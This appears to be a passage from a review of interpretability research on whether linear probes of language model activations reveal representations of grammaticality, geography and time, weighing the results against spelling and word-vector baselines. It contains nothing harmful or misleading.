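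The probes were not entirely specific to grammar, however. How acceptable a sentence sounds also depends on things like its plausibility, so Li and Kim used 26 sets of sentences that differed in the plausibility of events, factual truth, or qualities such as how easily the reader can picture the scene. Probes trained on grammar succeeded on these sets in 11.2% of cases, and probes trained on these sets succeeded on grammar in 11.5%. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast and tested on another succeeded in 55.9%. A few of the 26 sets accounted for most of the overlap with grammar.

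To find out whether the grammar probes depended on this overlap, they removed it from the probe's direction. If θ is the grammar direction and φ the average direction for the other properties, the new direction is

θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

For example, if θ is (3,1) and φ is (0,1), the result is (3,0), which has no component along φ. The adjusted probes did about as well as the originals. When φ was instead the average direction from other grammatical contrasts, the probes stopped working. The probes therefore relied mostly on a component that different kinds of grammatical error share, and that has little to do with plausibility or the other properties.

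### What remains of Katzir's objection

Katzir claims that language models have only likelihood to go on, but both studies are good evidence against this. Their probes separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than chance even when the model gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. The probes also work on kinds of error they were not trained on, which the training labels alone can't explain. Li and Kim conclude that the debate should move from whether models can represent grammaticality to which distinctions they learn and how.

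Models may learn the distinction partly from text about grammar. Li and Kim note that the training data may include language lessons and linguistics papers, even the BLiMP paper itself. Katzir also raises objections that probes can't resolve, such as that children learn grammar from far less text than models do. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Linguists still disagree about how much such models can contribute to their field. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) calls it short-sighted to dismiss them, while *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) rejects all of that paper's arguments that the models are useful for understanding human language.

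Katzir's objection holds up best as a claim about what models do. It concerned the judgments a model gives, and a probe's answer is not one of them. On BLiMP pairs with words like "ever", the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's own probabilities. The two sentences in a pair have nearly the same message, so differences in message probably don't explain much of this gap. Either the probe combines information in a way that the model doesn't, or the model represents grammatical errors but doesn't fully use that information to predict text.

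Neither study tested whether changing activations along the grammaticality direction makes the model write more or fewer errors. A direction that separates two classes well may have little effect on the output. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how a model handles conflicting instructions, the direction that separated the cases best was much worse at changing the model's behavior than one that separated them less well.

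## Reading coordinates and dates from the names of places and people

Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2023 that a linear probe can predict a city's latitude fairly well from Llama 2's activation over the city's name. They took this as a sign that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". A model trained on text would be expected to learn number, sentence structure and grammaticality, which are properties of language. It is less obvious that it would learn latitude, a fact about the world that most sentences mentioning a city don't give.

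*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had earlier found that the language models of its day encoded little more geographic information than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this weaker result to model size, since the largest model in that study had 345 million parameters and their own largest had 70 billion.

### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of places and three sets of people, works and events:

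| Dataset | Items | Examples | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Los Angeles, Caspian Sea | Latitude and longitude |
| United States | 29,997 | Fenway Park, Riverside County | Latitude and longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | Latitude and longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Cleopatra, Carl Sagan | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | Release date, 1950 to 2020 |
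| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 |

The world places include cities, lakes and buildings, and their names come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, because a model is unlikely to have learned where an obscure place is. For historical figures, they took up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade.

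They also removed some shortcuts from the data. About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would then read the state's name, so they changed the name to "Iowa's Dallas County". They kept all works by the same creator on one side of the train/test split, along with all New York locations in the same complex, such as an airport. Some imbalances remain. The data come from English Wikipedia, which favours English-speaking countries, and they include many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country.

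They then fitted a separate ridge regression to each layer's last-token activations in three sizes of Llama 2 and six sizes of Pythia, an older family of models.

### How accurate the probes are

These are the values of R² on test items, from a layer 60% of the way through the model:

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B, linear | Llama 2 70B, linear | Llama 2 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
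| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

A probe can reach an R² of 0.9 and still make large errors. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) got almost the same scores from Llama 2 7B for places and historical figures. The median error was about 760 km for places, a little more than the distance from Paris to Marseille, and 95 years for year of death. The scores are high despite these errors because the places span the whole world and the deaths span nearly 3,000 years.

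In all six datasets, R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher in larger models, and much higher in Llama 2 than in Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this second gap is because Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

The nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer of 256 units, scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear probe with any of the Llama models. With Llama 2 7B it did clearly worse on headlines (0.467 against 0.564), presumably because it overfitted. So the linear probe recovers nearly everything about location and date that this more flexible probe can.

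### What the spelling gives away

Some of this information is in the names themselves. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains its state, and many New York names contain a borough or a number. To measure how informative such cues are, in *How High Is 0.6?* Garg (2026) predicted the same coordinates and dates without a language model, from counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The R² was 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for the United States, 0.33 for New York, 0.60 for historical figures, 0.16 for artworks and 0.45 for headlines.

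The figure for world places is surprisingly high. Names from the same country tend to share a language, and a language has typical letter sequences, so spelling probably often identifies the country or region. Artworks may have the lowest figure because the split by creator prevents a probe from learning the spelling of an artist's name and using it on the artist's other works.

Garg then asks how much of the remaining variance the probe explains:

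(probe's R² − spelling's R²) / (1 − spelling's R²)

For Llama 2 70B on world places, this share is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77. It is 0.75 for the United States, 0.86 for artworks, 0.58 for historical figures and 0.54 for headlines. The model therefore adds a lot in all five cases. A better method of reading the spelling could lower these shares somewhat.

For New York the share is only 0.04, and Llama 2 7B does worse than spelling alone. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the New York score improved with model size, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg's result removes most of the support for this suggestion, since larger models may instead make better use of borough names and numbers.

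### Prompts and principal components

To test whether a model retrieves a place's location only when the text calls for it, Gurnee and Tegmark put different text before each name. Asking for the latitude and longitude, or saying that the place was in New York or the United States, made little or no difference to the probes' accuracy. The researchers had expected something like this, because a model reading left to right processes a name before any question that follows it, so it helps to have information ready for many possible questions.

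Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² more than the researchers expected, and they don't explain why. Each name had its own random tokens, so they may have made the activations vary in ways unrelated to location. Writing names in capitals also lowered R² somewhat, probably because the model splits capitalized names into unfamiliar fragments. The only change that clearly helped was to probe the full stop after a headline instead of the headline's last word. The model may collect information about the whole headline at the full stop.

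Probes with so many weights might memorize their training items, so Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the first few principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. As they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R² did. A probe with a few dozen weights or fewer could put places roughly in order, but it needed many more to get the distances right.

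They see this as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly, since location must account for a lot of the variation to appear in the top dozen components. The result does show that the probes don't depend on thousands of spare weights. But the top components could also separate continents or groups of countries, which would be enough to order places roughly from north to south.

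### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark's worry was that a model might represent only which country a place is in. A small example shows how well a probe could do in that case. Suppose an activation has three entries, one for Norway, one for Italy and one for Kenya, and each entry is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. The training set has two cities per country:

| City | Activation | Latitude | Prediction |
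|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (1,0,0) | 60 | 65 |
| Tromsø | (1,0,0) | 70 | 65 |
| Milan | (0,1,0) | 45 | 41.5 |
| Palermo | (0,1,0) | 38 | 41.5 |
| Nairobi | (0,0,1) | −1 | −2.5 |
| Mombasa | (0,0,1) | −4 | −2.5 |

Without a penalty, the best weights are the average latitudes of the three countries: 65, 41.5 and −2.5. The squared errors add up to 79 and the squared distances from the overall mean to about 4,775, so R² is 0.98. The probe would also predict a latitude of 65 for a new Norwegian city, even though the activations don't encode that Norway is north of Italy.

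Barenholtz tried the same thing with the real data, predicting each place to be at the average position of its country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe on Llama 2 achieved. A score of 0.91 therefore can't show, by itself, that a model represents anything finer than countries.

The probe on Llama 2 7B was poor at locating places within a country. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's country, R² rose from 0.88 to about 0.93. Predictions of dates were similarly poor within a single century, where the correlation between the predicted and true year of death was 0.12.

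Still, the activations contain more about a place's location than its country. The United States dataset lies within one country, and the probe reached 0.864 there, although a list of states could also explain that score. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear fit could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its overall R² was close to zero, as expected, but it ordered places within a country better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. If the model had only one direction per country, the new probe would have had nothing to find. The original probe probably did worse within countries because errors between countries are much larger, so training set its weights mostly to avoid those.

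### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe by leaving a country out of the training data and seeing where the probe put it. In the example above, if Norway is left out, the first entry is zero for every training city, so the penalty keeps that entry's weight at zero. The probe then predicts only its constant term for Norwegian cities, which is 19.5, the average latitude of Italy and Kenya. This puts Norway at the latitude of the Sahara. If the model instead has a direction for latitude, a probe fitted to Italy and Kenya should find it and put Norway north of Italy.

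They scored the results with proximity error instead of R², because a mistake of 500 km matters much more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. If a probe puts Lyon 300 km from its true position, and 40 out of 1,000 places have predictions closer to the real Lyon than that, Lyon's error is 0.04. Perfect predictions give 0 and random ones average 0.5.

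For Llama 2 70B, the average errors were:

| Dataset | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | One country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | One state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | One borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | One century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | One decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | One year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

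For world places the error more than doubled, but it stayed far below 0.5. That standard is slightly too easy, because 0.5 is the error of random guesses, and the probe in the Norway example puts the missing country in the middle of the map. Always guessing the middle does better than random, since even for a place on the edge of the map, fewer than half of all other places are closer to it than the middle is. If places were spread evenly over a circular map and the probe got all the others right, guessing the middle would give an average error of about 0.29. This is only a rough guide, because the real map is not a circle and the places are not evenly spread. Compared with 0.29, the results for countries and states are still good, but the New York result of 0.433 is worse than always guessing the middle.

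On maps of the predictions, the probe tended to put a country missing from its training data in roughly the right direction from the centre of that data, but not in the right place. The same was true of American states. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probe had found something the model learned, and had memorized only the conversion from the model's coordinates to degrees.

It is weak because a model could have membership features for larger areas too. If Norway, Sweden and Finland all activate a feature for northern Europe, a probe fitted without Norway can learn from Sweden that this feature goes with high latitudes, and will put Norway in the north. Gurnee and Tegmark say they can't rule out such a hierarchy, and they suspect the model uses something like it. They conjecture that the model represents each place as a mixture of nearby reference points, on several scales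 at once, and that larger models have more of these points.

A harder test leaves out more places at once, so that the missing ones have few neighbours in the training data. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and R² was negative for both Llama 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B. This is compatible with the maps, because R² falls when a probe puts a continent in the right direction but at the wrong distance. However, such a probe could not be used to locate a continent left out of its training data.

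Probes predicted dates better than coordinates when a group was left out of training. Leaving out a century barely changed the error, but most missing centuries have a century on either side, so the probe only has to interpolate. When Barenholtz split the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out each in turn, R² for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.78 to 0.19, which is poor but above zero.

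### Cities, lakes, books and films

A model could also have one direction for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. A probe trained on both could add the two directions together and read either, so its success wouldn't show that the model has a single direction for latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving one kind of item at a time out of the training data, though they never left out the kind that made up most of the dataset.

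With Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and from 0.173 to 0.203 for places in the United States. For historical figures, it stayed at 0.149. Because these probes carried over well, the model seems to use largely the same directions for different kinds of place and person. Artworks were the main exception, as their error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put books mostly in the right order, but it dated the whole group too early or too late. This is probably because the songs, films and books in the data come from different parts of the period.

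### Newer models

Llama 2 is an old model by now. Later studies have repeated the main result with newer ones, though mostly on a smaller scale.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) is the widest replication. It fitted ridge probes to 17 models from five families, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-4, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, the probe predicted latitude and longitude for held-out cities with an R² between 0.43 and 0.68, compared with near zero when the labels were shuffled. These scores are much lower than 0.9, but each probe learned from only 36 of the study's 45 cities, instead of more than 30,000. The probes' success with so few cities suggests that location accounts for a good part of the difference between these activations.

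The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) used the original world dataset with Llama 3 8B Instruct and predicted positions on a globe rather than a flat map. The average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. But this excludes about 7,000 places for which the model named the wrong country when prompted. The remaining places are the ones on which the model is most accurate, so the error for the full dataset would be larger.

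In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for the release dates of artworks from 1950 to 2020 and probed the models' activations. The rank correlations between predicted and true dates were 0.87 and 0.84, but within five-year windows the correlation was below 0.3. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models encode time in relative terms and not exactly. But their probes were typically off by seven or eight years, which would scramble the order of works from the same five years in any case.

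They also found that giving the model a role does matter. They asked about years in the terms of American presidents, sometimes after telling the model to play a dead historical figure such as Marilyn Monroe. With Llama, the role raised the probe's typical error from 2.6 to 10.8 years but lowered the rank correlation only from 0.996 to 0.974, so it seems to have shifted the dates without changing their order much. Llama's own answers to yes-or-no questions about release dates also got worse, falling from 85% correct without a role to 39% with one.

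Probes of models that process images can also predict where a photograph was taken. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) probed models trained on images alone and models trained on images with text. For the models trained with text, R² reached about 0.8 on photographs of landmarks and streets. For the models trained without text, R² averaged over all types of image was mostly below 0.3. The two groups may have trained on different images, so Locatelli and colleagues also compared models trained on the same collection. A model with 600 million parameters trained with captions scored 0.73 on landmarks, while a model with 7 billion parameters trained without them scored 0.56. Text evidently helps a lot, but probes can recover some information about location from models trained without it.

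Asking these models for the location did make a difference. Without a question, the information faded in the later layers of some models, and in Gemma 3 R² became negative. When asked for the coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL reached an R² of 0.88 on landmarks. Training may have rewarded the models less for keeping a building's location available when they are shown a photograph of it than when they are given its name.

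### Does size help?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world dataset through many families of models, from very small versions of BERT to Llama 2. R² rose steadily with size in each family, and even tiny models gave a recognizable map. But size was not the only factor, since BERT Large did as well as a Pythia model three times as big, and the multilingual XLM-R did worse than comparable models even though its training text came from more of the world.

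Larger models also have longer activations, which give the probe more weights to work with. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out as the reason for the larger models' higher scores by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which doubled its length and slightly lowered the scores. This is a weak test because a copy gives the probe no new patterns to use. Barenholtz ran a better test by cutting the activations of both Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B to 300 principal components. This lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02 and left Llama 2 well ahead, so the length of the activations can't explain the difference between the two models.

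Wu and colleagues found no such trend. Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, while Qwen2.5 72B, which is over 100 times larger, scored 0.58 and 0.45. Locatelli and colleagues also found no clear effect of size among models trained on images with text. The simplest explanation for the difference from the earlier results is that larger models mostly improve on obscure places. Small models may already encode the locations of 45 world cities, and scores from so few cities are too noisy to reveal a modest trend.

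### Regions that the models know less well

Godey and colleagues found that the probes' errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America and smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Errors fell on every continent as the Pythia models grew, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. The errors also became more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

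The Gini coefficient can rise even when the error falls in every region. If the error falls from 100 to 20 in one region and from 300 to 100 in another, the gap between them shrinks from 200 to 80. But the larger error is now five times the smaller one instead of three times, so the coefficient rises. Larger models' errors are more unequal in this relative sense.

Godey and colleagues looked for the cause in the training text. They counted country names in a sample of the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found that errors tended to be smaller in countries mentioned more often. The correlation was mild, and it wasn't significant in the smallest model. A place's population didn't correlate with the error.

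The probe could cause some of the gap. It learns from places in English Wikipedia, so it has more examples from some regions than others. Ridge regression also pulls the probe's predictions towards the average of the training data, which distorts them most for places far from that average, such as those in Oceania.

Which region has the largest error also depends on the measure. For Gemma 3 12B, Locatelli and colleagues report a median error of 753 km for landmarks in Europe, 3,965 km in South America and 7,259 km in Oceania. The proximity error is 0.201 in Europe, 0.025 in South America and 0.039 in Oceania. About two-thirds of the landmarks are in Europe, so even a small error there leaves many other predictions closer to the true location. In South America, a prediction can be thousands of kilometres off and still be closer than nearly all the others.

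But *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) found evidence of a regional gap without using probes. It tested how well models could reconstruct routes that people had travelled. The models consistently did worse in Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, South America and South Asia than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. For Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, the difference between Africa and North America was as large as 50%. The one outlier was GPT-4.1, which did unusually well in South Asia, where most of the routes were hiking trails in Bhutan.

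## How much of the map word co-occurrence already supplies

Llama 2 learned where places are from text alone, but much simpler methods can also extract some geography from text. The natural baseline is static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. If a probe on these vectors predicted latitude as well as a probe on Llama 2's activations, Llama 2's score would not be evidence that its activations encode anything more than which words occur together. Any gap between the two scores roughly measures what the language model adds.

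### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, started from the idea that newspapers mention nearby cities in similar contexts. They took three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and applied latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. They measured how similar the vectors were for every pair of 50 large American cities. Then they used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together.

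Position along one axis of the plane correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper), and position along the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). This map was cruder than the one produced by 28 students from Memphis, who marked the same cities on paper and whose average positions correlated at 0.81 with longitude and 0.83 with latitude. But Louwerse and Zwaan used coordinates only to score the text-based map, so its geography can't have come from training labels, as it can with a probe.

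Newspaper articles often begin with a city and its state, so shared state names could have made nearby cities look alike. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two cities appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion-word collection, and got correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) mentions similar results from novels, including a study that looked for the layout of Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*.

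Later researchers probed word vectors by fitting linear maps from them to known facts. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015) predicted attributes of countries and cities in this way and cut the error of a baseline by 30%. *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) fitted a linear map to 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. Vectors from latent semantic analysis did best, with a median error of 1,159 km. The median error for GloVe was between 1,681 and 3,086 km, depending on the version, while placing cities at random would give about 10,000 km. The largest errors mostly involved cities that share a name with something more famous. For example, a static embedding has only one vector for "Kobe", which covers both the Japanese city and the better-known basketball player Kobe Bryant.

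*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared Word2Vec with five small transformers on 3,527 cities. It measured how much a probe's average error fell when the probe was fitted to the cities' real positions instead of shuffled ones. With a linear probe, the reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for BERT Large and 36% to 47% for the other transformers. With a nonlinear probe, the reduction was largest for Word2Vec, at 67%, followed by BERT Large at 59%.

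Gurnee and Tegmark discuss these precedents and set them aside. They object that the studies of word vectors used only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that the transformers tested in 2021 were small. Famous cities are indeed the easiest case, but the 2021 study had thousands of cities, not hundreds. And the small size of its transformers doesn't explain why Word2Vec, which has no layers at all, did about as well as they did. (The study may have underrated the transformers, since it averaged the last four layers and barely tuned its probes.)

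In 2023, neither side had a comparison of language models and older methods on the same names. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, found the Llama 2 result unsurprising given the earlier work, and argued that such studies should use older models as baselines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, thought it unclear whether language models did better than the older methods.

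### The same names, with and without a language model

Barenholtz made that comparison in 2026. The first version of the paper analysed 272 cities. The revised version, from October 2026, replaces that analysis with one of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, using their split into training and test items.

The static baseline represents a name by the average of its words' vectors. "Iowa's Dallas County" becomes the average of the vectors for "Iowa", "Dallas" and "County", and the order of the words makes no difference. Barenholtz fitted ridge probes to these averages and to the activations of two language models. The values of R² on test items were:

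| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Word vectors alone explain about half of the variance, and Llama 2 7B explains much more. This answers Marcus's doubt, at least for these names.

It is less clear that the static scores reflect what the training text says about each place. Garg's counts of letter sequences, which contain no co-occurrence between words, reached 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for historical figures, slightly more than any of the three embeddings. Like spelling, word vectors often give away a name's language, because French words occur mostly near other French words. A probe could get a good part of its 0.5 by recognizing that a name is French or Japanese. (fastText also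 builds its vectors from fragments of words, which may be why it did best of the three.)

### Vectors for particular places and people

Averaging also ignores which place a name refers to. Barenholtz avoided this by using Wikipedia2Vec, a static embedding that doesn't use a transformer and has vectors for Wikipedia articles as well as for words. The article on the city of Kobe therefore has a different vector from the article on Kobe Bryant.

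These vectors reached an R² of about 0.79 for coordinates, similar to Pythia 2.8B, and matched Llama 2 7B for year of death. Barenholtz concludes that once the right place or person is identified, fixed associations can reproduce most of the probes' performance.

But R² understates how much more accurate Llama 2 7B is than the article vectors for a typical place. Its median error was 758 km, less than a third of the 2,448 km for the article vectors. If one probe missed every place by 20 degrees, and another missed nine places in ten by 5 degrees and the tenth by 61, their average squared errors would be nearly equal (400 and 395), and so would their R², but the first probe's median error would be four times as large. Llama 2's errors seem to follow the second pattern, with most places fairly close and a few very far off.

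The article vectors also have two advantages that Llama 2 lacks. Each vector is already matched to the right article, whereas Llama 2 gets only a name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets, and an encyclopedia tends to state where a place is. The kind of text seems to matter, because Konkol and colleagues got smaller errors from an embedding trained on 7 billion words of Wikipedia and news than from the same type trained on 58 billion words of web pages. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and calls the result an existence proof. It shows that fixed associations can hold this much geography, but not that Llama 2's geography consists of them.

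Only 89% of the places and 63% of the people have an article vector, and these are easier to predict than the rest. Llama 2 7B scored 0.89 for latitude on places with an article vector and 0.70 on places without one. GloVe's score also fell, from 0.48 to 0.34. Comparing the methods on items with an article vector is therefore reasonably fair, but all the scores are higher than they would be on the full datasets.

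### Sorting by country and by century

Barenholtz tests a method that guesses the average position of each place's country, and calls it an oracle because it uses the true country. It outperformed every probe on Llama 2. Its R² of 0.96 for latitude means that only 4% of the variance lies within countries, so ordering places correctly within their countries can add at most 0.04 to R². The gap between GloVe and Llama 2 7B is 0.41, so nearly all of it must have another cause. Most likely, the probe on Llama 2's activations puts more places in or near the right country.

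Year of death is an even more extreme case. Knowing only the century in which each person died would give an R² very close to 1. Knowing only whether they died before 500, from 500 to 1400, or after 1400 would give 0.80, slightly more than the 0.78 of the probe on Llama 2 7B. A probe could therefore reach 0.78 without distinguishing someone who died in 1500 from someone who died in 1900.

Within these groups, no set of vectors gives good predictions. Predicted and true latitude within countries correlated at 0.35 for Llama 2 7B and 0.20 for Pythia 2.8B. Predicted and true year of death within centuries correlated at 0.12 for Llama 2, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.05 for both GloVe and Word2Vec. Barenholtz takes this as a sign that the language models mostly do the same coarse sorting as the word vectors, only better, and expects that richer word associations would improve the sorting too.

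That account does not easily explain why a new probe found geographic order within countries after Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama 2's activations. The same removal raised Pythia's within-country correlations from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

To find out whether this finer order came from word associations, Barenholtz then also subtracted whatever the GloVe vectors could predict beyond the country. As a control, a separate run removed random directions that accounted for the same share of the variance. These are the correlations for Llama 2 7B:

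| What was removed | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or century | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| The same, plus random directions | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| The same, plus what GloVe predicts | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

GloVe accounts for some of the order within countries, since removing its part reduced that order more than removing random directions did. But most of the order remained, so Llama 2's activations contain information about where places lie within a country that the word vectors of their names don't supply, at least not linearly. There was little order within centuries, and GloVe accounted for most of it.

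When Barenholtz joined each GloVe vector to the corresponding Llama 2 activation and gave both to one probe, the scores stayed the same, so the word vectors added nothing to what Llama 2 already has. The vectors for Wikipedia articles would be a harder test than GloVe because they contain much more information about each place. If a correlation of 0.4 within countries remained after subtracting what those vectors predict, word associations would be a much less plausible explanation.

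### Whole continents and periods

A probe that has learned only how to sort places into familiar groups should fail on a group that is missing from its training data. The word vectors provide a baseline for Barenholtz's tests with missing continents and periods. Here are the values of R² when the test items were a random fifth of the data, followed by the values when they were a whole continent or period:

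| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 → −0.52 | 0.55 → −0.89 | 0.50 → −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 → −0.40 | 0.60 → −0.94 | 0.43 → −0.16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.75 → −0.31 | 0.79 → −0.74 | 0.68 → 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 → −0.22 | 0.89 → −0.64 | 0.78 → 0.19 |

Barenholtz computed each of the second values from the predictions for all five missing groups together. A separate R² for each continent would mean little, because places on one continent have similar coordinates, so even a moderate error is large compared with their spread.

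These scores are compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes do better than chance on countries missing from the training data, partly because zero is the wrong standard here. A probe gets an R² of zero by always predicting the average of all the test items. When a continent is missing from the training data, a probe with no information about it can only predict the average of the other continents, which is further from the test items and so scores below zero.

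If three continents of equal size have longitudes of −90, 20 and 100, the overall average is 10. For each continent, a probe that has learned nothing predicts the average of the other two, which it was fitted to. Its predictions are 60, 5 and −35, with errors of 150, 15 and 135. The squared errors add up to 40,950 and the squared distances from the overall average to 18,200, so R² is −1.25. A probe that has learned something about longitude might move its predictions for the outer two continents in the right direction, but not far enough, and predict 40, 5 and −10. Its R² is still negative, at −0.61.

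With five continents of equal size and no spread within them, a probe that had learned nothing would score 1 − (5/4)², or −0.56. The real continents differ in size and have some spread, so this is only a rough guide. By that standard, Llama 2's score of −0.22 for latitude suggests that the probe learned something that carries over to new continents, while −0.64 for longitude suggests that it learned very little that does.

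The two tests also count errors differently. Under proximity error, which Gurnee and Tegmark used, a country in the right part of the map scores well even if it is 2,000 km out of place, while R² uses the square of the full distance. A country left out of the training data also usually has neighbours that were included, while a whole continent has few.

The errors for single continents support this explanation. When the Americas were left out of the training data, the median error in longitude for places there was 142 degrees for GloVe and 153 degrees for Llama 2 7B. A probe that put every American city at 60 degrees east, very roughly the average longitude of the places on the other continents, would do about as well. For Asia, which has Europe on one side and Oceania on the other, Llama 2's median error in latitude was only 6.5 degrees.

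The results for dates were similar. The median error for people who died between 1600 and 1814 was 97 years with Llama 2 7B and 183 with GloVe, about the same as when the probes' training data included that period. Guessing the average of the other periods would have been off by roughly 300 years or more, so both sets of vectors allow a probe to fill in a missing period from the periods on either side. The probes did much worse outside the range of their training data, where Llama 2's median error was 509 years for deaths before 1151 and 337 years for deaths after 1814.

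If Llama 2 had a single direction for longitude and nothing else that varied with it, a probe trained without the Americas should have found that direction and placed the Americas correctly. The probe's failure to do so is good evidence against the model being that simple. It doesn't prove that the direction is missing, because ridge regression spreads its weights over every pattern that predicts longitude in the training data. Many of these patterns may mark particular parts of Europe or Asia, which wouldn't help the probe place an American city such as Chicago.

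### What the baseline can settle

Barenholtz's main conclusion is that a high probe score alone can't distinguish a representation of location from fixed associations between words. The article vectors are enough to establish this, since they score 0.79 and nobody would say that a table of fixed vectors computes where anything is.

The further suggestion that Llama 2's advantage consists of richer associations of the same kind has less support. Barenholtz argues that static vectors set only a lower limit on what associations can do, and averaging the vectors without regard to word order probably does understate what they can do. But almost any score could then be due to still richer associations, so the suggestion is testable only if it rules something out. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose true location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Paris, Texas,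 would be an example. If a model's activations placed it correctly among nearby Texan towns, the usual associations of the word "Paris" could not be the reason.

The failure on missing continents is the best evidence for Barenholtz's reading, though GloVe and Llama 2 fail to different degrees. The best evidence against it, for now, is the order that remains within countries.

The reanalysis also covers models only up to 7 billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark got their best results with 70 billion. The larger model's R² for world places was only 0.03 higher, but it might differ more in how well it orders places within a country or handles a missing continent. Testing static vectors on artworks would also be useful, because the gap between spelling (R² of 0.16) and Llama 2 70B (0.885) is much larger there.

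### The dispute over "world model"

Gurnee and Tegmark define a world model as a coherent model of the process that generated the data, and contrast it with a large collection of superficial statistics. They write in the abstract that their results support the view that language models learn "literal world models". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they call a model of space and time a necessary ingredient of a larger world model, and only conjecture that the directions they found underlie a causal model that Llama 2 uses for prediction.

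Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the inference. He argued that a model of the world has to support reliable answers to new questions, which a correlation with location doesn't do. He pointed out that the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake no person would make.

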